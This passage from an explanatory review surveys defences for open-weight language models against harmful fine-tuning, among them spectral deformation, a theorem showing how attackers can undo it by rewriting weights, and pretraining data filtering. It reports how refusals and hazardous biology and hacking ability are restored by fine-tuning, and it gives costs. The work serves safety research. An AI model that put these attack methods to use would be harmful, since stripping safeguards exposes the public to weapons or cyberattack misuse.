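k = √(2LD²/ε) − 1

steps. With L = 2, D = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 19 steps. If the curvature is 10,000 times higher, it is 1,999 steps, or about 100 times as many. For ordinary gradient descent on losses that are not convex, the corresponding formula grows with the square of L.

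These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough. No method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to do much better on every convex loss with the same curvature, but training a particular model may take far fewer steps. Proving that the curvature is higher therefore does not yet prove that an attack on a particular model will be slow.

Rosati and colleagues also considered two other ways to slow training. A protector could look for starting weights from which training gets stuck at a high loss, but such weights are rare in large networks, hard to find, and easy to escape with a little random noise. A protector could also increase the distance D, but fine-tuning starts from weights that are already close to good ones, and attempts to do this have not worked well.

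### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

A model can have much higher curvature and still give the same answers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. With a = 1 and b = 1, the output equals the input. It still does with a = 100 and b = 0.01, but a small change in b now affects the output 100 times as much. With a squared loss and an input of 1, the curvature with respect to b is a², so it rises from 1 to 10,000.

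Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, applies this idea to large networks. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. The protector multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number α, often 10,000 or more, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of the loss is at least a constant times the largest singular value of such a matrix. The constant depends on how well the stretched directions line up with the rest of the calculation and can be close to zero, so they stretch 25 directions in each of five layers rather than a single direction.

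If the outside trainer uses a learning rate that suited the original model, training now diverges and ruins the model, while a rate low enough to be stable makes changes too small to have any effect. Preparing ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds, far less time than TAR needs for its thousands of simulated training steps.

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B. In each test, they fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology until it answered more than 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly or its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. They counted a doubling as divergence and therefore as a success for the defence. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. ELM and GradDiff are unlearning methods.

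| Defence | Accuracy before the attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 steps to target | 20 steps to target |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30 steps |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 70 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 steps |
| ELM and SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4% | Diverged | Diverged |

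All ten earlier defences failed at one or more of the five learning rates in the full test. A tester who had used only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR works. With SpecDef, every run at all five rates diverged within about ten steps. Three curvature-aware optimisers also failed to get around SpecDef, although one of them, Muon, failed reliably only with a multiplier of 100,000.

SpecDef had little effect on ordinary use. For multipliers from 1,000 to 1 billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

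A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because higher curvature also produces larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it stays stable. In a LoRA test on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, the undefended version took 580 steps to reach a target score of 0.6 at the lowest learning rate. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 16 steps with an average score of 0.67, although at least one diverged. With α = 10,000, all the runs diverged. So the relation between curvature and training time is less simple than the formula suggests, and the practical protection comes mainly from divergence.

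SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it raises the curvature for any training data. In these tests, it meets the requirements for stability and resistance but not for trainability. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods could restrict the effect to particular data, as condition-number immunization is meant to do.

### The limit theorem

In the same paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo this kind of defence with a predictable amount of effort. They consider networks made of weight matrices with activation functions in between, and assume that the inputs are limited in size and that neither the activation functions nor their first two derivatives amplify changes much. Under these assumptions, a protector can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs almost unchanged only by changing the weight matrices. The result extends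 to other common architectures, including those behind language models, under further technical conditions.

Let M be the largest singular value in any of the weight matrices. For any whole number k, an outside trainer with enough knowledge can rewrite the model so that it gives the same outputs but has no singular value above

M^(1/k)

The rewritten model is at most about k times as large. If M is 1 million, a model three times as large reduces it to 100, and one six times as large reduces it to 10. Fine-tuning then takes roughly as many steps as it did originally, though each step takes more compute. This favours the attacker, because a protector who squares M only doubles the model size the attacker needs.

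Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. They applied SpecDef to all its layers, which more than doubled the model's size. Restoring normal training then required enlarging it again, by a factor of about 4 for α = 100,000, 6 for 1 million and 10 for 10 million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The undefended model lost its refusals within 10 steps, so if the enlarged model needs no more than that, fine-tuning it takes little more than a minute. A tenfold increase would be a more serious obstacle for a model that already fills many processors, though not for a well-funded group.

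The theorem gives an amount of resources that is certain to be enough for the attack, but does not prove that the attacker needs that much. Rosati and colleagues think that general attacks needing fewer resources are unlikely, but concede that SpecDef is not designed to hide its changes, which could make it easier to undo. A developer therefore could not use the theorem to promise that removing the defence will take at least a certain amount of resources.

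They conclude that the attack works on any defence whose only effect is to slow harmful training, but their theorem covers only defences that raise the largest curvature and leave the outputs nearly unchanged. Condition-number immunization also slows training through curvature, but it can work by lowering the smallest curvature, which the theorem doesn't directly cover. RepNoise and TAR change how a model responds to hazardous text. If such a method removed the hazardous knowledge, restoring normal training speed would not bring it back. However, the tests by Qi and colleagues suggest that these two methods mostly left it in place.

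Rosati and colleagues think slowing training could still help prevent the accidental removal of safeguards. SpecDef could do this only if the developer also found a way to let harmless fine-tuning succeed.

### Does removing information guarantee slow recovery?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the absence of information about a harmful task in a model's features is not enough to guarantee that the model resists training on that task. RepNoise is based on the reasoning that a trainer would have to start from nothing if the features held no such information.

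Their counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct label equals x, and the model's output is ax. At a = 0, the output is always 0, so the mutual information between the output and the label is zero. The squared loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. Mutual information alone therefore can't provide a general guarantee that an attack will take more than one step.

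Now suppose the model's output is abx, where a and b are weights and x is the input. The output is 0 for every input both when a = 0, b = 1 and when a = 0, b = 0, so the mutual information is zero in both cases. Gradient descent learns the task in one step from the first pair of weights but never learns it from the second, where the gradient is zero in every direction. Recovery time therefore depends on which of these solutions the protector's method finds, and mutual information doesn't distinguish them.

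Rosati and colleagues removed BERT-Tiny's ability to do a classification task, lowering its accuracy from 91.7% to 53.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The unlearned model took 252 steps on average to relearn the task, compared with 75 for a version that had never learned it, so it looked unusually resistant to training. In one run, they then rewrote its weights in an equivalent form that left its outputs and internal features unchanged, and relearning took 25 steps instead of 280. The extra resistance had come from the form of the weights, not from missing information.

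Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness in immunized image generators, which lost much of their resistance when the attacker started from different weights that produced the same outputs. If an attacker can easily switch between equivalent forms of a model, a guarantee has to hold for the form that learns fastest. The same objection applies to guarantees based on filtering a model's pretraining data.

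Removing information can still slow an attack in practice. To prove that it does, a protector would have to establish an upper limit on the progress that any permitted kind of training could make at each point of the run, including after the model's features have begun to change. Rosati and colleagues do not have such a proof. Their formula for recovery time instead gives conditions under which an attack is sure to be fast.

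A developer can also restrict the trainer by keeping part of the model out of reach. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which users can train most of the weights while the provider protects a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the assumption that this would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Any guarantee for such a release depends on that assumption. Freezing alone would not protect the part, because someone who has the complete file can train any weight in it. If encryption did protect it, the model would be less open.

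## Is absent knowledge harder to restore than blocked knowledge?

If a model lacks hazardous information, an attacker needs to supply it, though recovery may still be fast. A photograph protected with added noise still contains its original information, and networks trained on such photographs can still learn useful features. A blocked language model may also keep its knowledge, since Qi and colleagues largely restored what RepNoise and TAR had blocked, and they supplied no hazardous facts to do so.

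A model that has never seen a subject has to be taught it. Suppose a hazardous skill depends on 1,000 unrelated facts, each with four equally likely possibilities. Specifying them all takes 2,000 bits of information, and harmless text contains none of it. Unlocking a model that already knows the facts might take a single bit, enough to switch it from refusing to answering. Real facts are rarely unrelated, so a model could infer some of them from permitted text, which makes the true difference smaller than in this example.

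Developers can create such ignorance by pretraining data filtering, which means removing documents about a subject before training begins.

### Filtering out a subject before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the expert knowledge that the biosecurity part of WMDP tests. Their filter had two stages:

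1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then searched all the training documents and accepted those with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining set.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, checked the remaining documents and rejected those that it rated as too likely to be hazardous.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers preferred to remove too much. For the first 500 billion tokens, they rejected every document that the first stage had flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier's results only for the final 50 billion tokens, and only in one of their two main filtered versions.

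A model can score 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

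The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal features for harmful text. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores further than filtering did. But filtering lasted much longer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the defences applied after pretraining withstood.

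Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles gave the clearest evidence that filtered models and circuit-broken models differed in the knowledge they contained. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject. The articles could not supply facts about biological weapons, so they could only reactivate knowledge that a model still had.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $140 at $4 per processor-hour. Every run used the same learning rate, which is a limitation because TAR had looked strong at some learning rates and failed at others. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could recover more.

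### How much text brings the knowledge back?

Three other teams, using harmless subjects, measured how much text on the removed subject an attacker must train a filtered model on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medicine from educational web pages. All three teams compared filtering with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes a trained model's features for the unwanted subject towards a random vector.

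| Experiment | Protection | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | RMU | 13 million |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering out documents | 0.10 million |
| | Filtering out documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
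| | Filtering out single tokens | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering out documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

In Rathi and Radford's largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to restore medical knowledge after whole documents were filtered out as after RMU. When the filter instead replaced only the medical words and phrases with a marker, the attacker needed 13 times as much text as after RMU. This finer filter also catches medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Before any attack, the model trained with it understood medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For the document filter, the fraction was 1/30.

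The 0.10 million tokens is hard to reconcile with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. At the batch size that O'Brien and colleagues used, 0.10 million tokens is about three training steps. But O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical research papers. Their unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the style of research papers, without learning much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the kind of article that the attacker used, so the filtered model had more to learn.

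The attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked best against each model. Testing both sets of models on the same subject and questions, with the same search for good settings, would show how much of the difference comes from the filters.

The last row of the table combines absent and blocked knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Compared with filtering alone, this tripled the amount of text an attacker needed at 113 million parameters and multiplied it by 20 at 1.03 billion. A model that has trained against a subject can be harder to teach than one that has seen less of it. The timing seems to matter, since RMU also trains the model against the subject but added little when applied after pretraining. Even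 so, the 2.09 million tokens the attacker needed were only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and every protection in the experiment eventually failed.

Teaching a model falsehoods worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the results to the training data. This resembles adding noise to images to teach a classifier wrong associations. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

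### Filters that leave too much behind

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that partial filtering may achieve little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that did equally well on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

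Halving the data is very different from removing a subject. If 20 documents contain a fact and a developer drops each one with probability one half, the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. So the result is weak evidence against thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on details of the filter that developers often don't report.

Thorough filtering also removes harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues point out that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it rejects are relevant, so a developer who uses it loses more harmless documents than hazardous ones. If a fact appears in 100 hazardous documents, two of them on average would still remain in the training data.

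Shilov and colleagues propose a method that is less sensitive to labelling mistakes. During training, documents labelled as hazardous can change only a small, reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. Hazardous documents that the classifier missed also mainly changed these weights, so zeroing them removed much of what the model had learned from those documents too. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, as many as after the stricter filter, but the method slowed general learning by 6%.

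### Refusals, toxic text and hacking

Filtering helps less when the harmful behaviour doesn't depend on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general dispositions such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model needs no special knowledge to be offensive or to stop refusing, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it much.

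In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop weapons, and simpler behaviour, such as writing offensive text. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower scientific topics.

A developer can still train a filtered model to refuse, though the type of filter matters. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had individual tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model whose training data had whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

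Computer security knowledge is difficult to filter out because the same understanding of code helps people find, exploit and repair a flaw. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a direct comparison for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody had set out to train the model to hack, but its hacking ability rose as Moonshot expanded its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced the increase to security material in the later training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

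Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of its choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released version therefore kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

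Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training, so the cuts came too late to undo what K3 had learned in pretraining. The comparison therefore doesn't test filtering from the start. Removing security material from pretraining as well might have had a larger effect. But a model trained on enough ordinary code may be able to work out a lot about how programs fail, as a good programmer can. An attacker also has less reason to restore the missing material when the released model already solves four tasks in five.

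### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model that never learned hazardous information can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Their resistance to fine-tuning didn't help, because their weights didn't have to change.

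Circuit breaking addressed this weakness because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with circuit breaking often failed to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it. Combining it with filtering therefore protects against more kinds of misuse than either does alone. But every combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

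O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for a document can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project that requires combining many papers or finding out why an experiment failed. Wallace and colleagues report that web browsing had substantially improved OpenAI's models on tests of biological risk, and they trained gpt-oss to browse better as part of their simulated misuse.

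The same property could be useful in a closed model. A provider could keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database that contains it. Anyone can connect an open model to such a database.

### Is good training data a real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues think attackers may find it harder to get suitable data than to run extra fine-tuning steps, which cost little. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly hazardous material to require rarer expertise. That figure covers the test questions as well as the documents, so it probably overstates what an attacker would need to spend on a comparable collection.

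Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They combined public biology datasets with internal ones, including one on practical laboratory knowledge. They also used another model to insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could learn to find them. They note that assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

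The resulting model still did worse than human experts at correcting protocols. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached the company's "High" level of biological capability. This result can't be credited to filtering, since gpt-oss had kept much of its biology data. But the test suggests that money and in-house data don't quickly produce every skill a model lacks.

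*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of words. Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the models much worse at tasks involving viruses, and fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored their performance for less than $80. But to predict a family's proteins well, the models needed examples from that family and did not readily generalise from others. Computation was therefore a much smaller obstacle than access to the right sequences. The paper suggests controlling access to such data, which can work only if the sequences are not already public.

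Text is harder to control. Once one person has assembled a good collection, others can copy it. Filtering a training set doesn't remove the documents from the web, and an attacker could find them with the same classifier a developer used to filter them out. An unfiltered model might be able to write some of the teaching material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, but their training data came from a public web collection.

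Researchers could test how much of an obstacle data is by fixing the model and computing budget and varying only the training material. One group of attackers could use a dataset assembled by experts, a second only what non-experts found in a set time, and a third only text written by a different model. If the non-experts' dataset restored nearly as much ability as the experts' did, data would be a weak obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues leave for future work the question of how the effort of building a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

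Such an experiment would also have to check that the attacker's documents contain the answers to the test questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, the documents and the WMDP questions covered the same subject, but the documents may not have contained the answer to every question. Some of the resistance might then come from gaps in the documents. Researchers could find out which questions the documents answer by giving the relevant ones to an unprotected model in its prompt, and then measure relearning on those questions alone.
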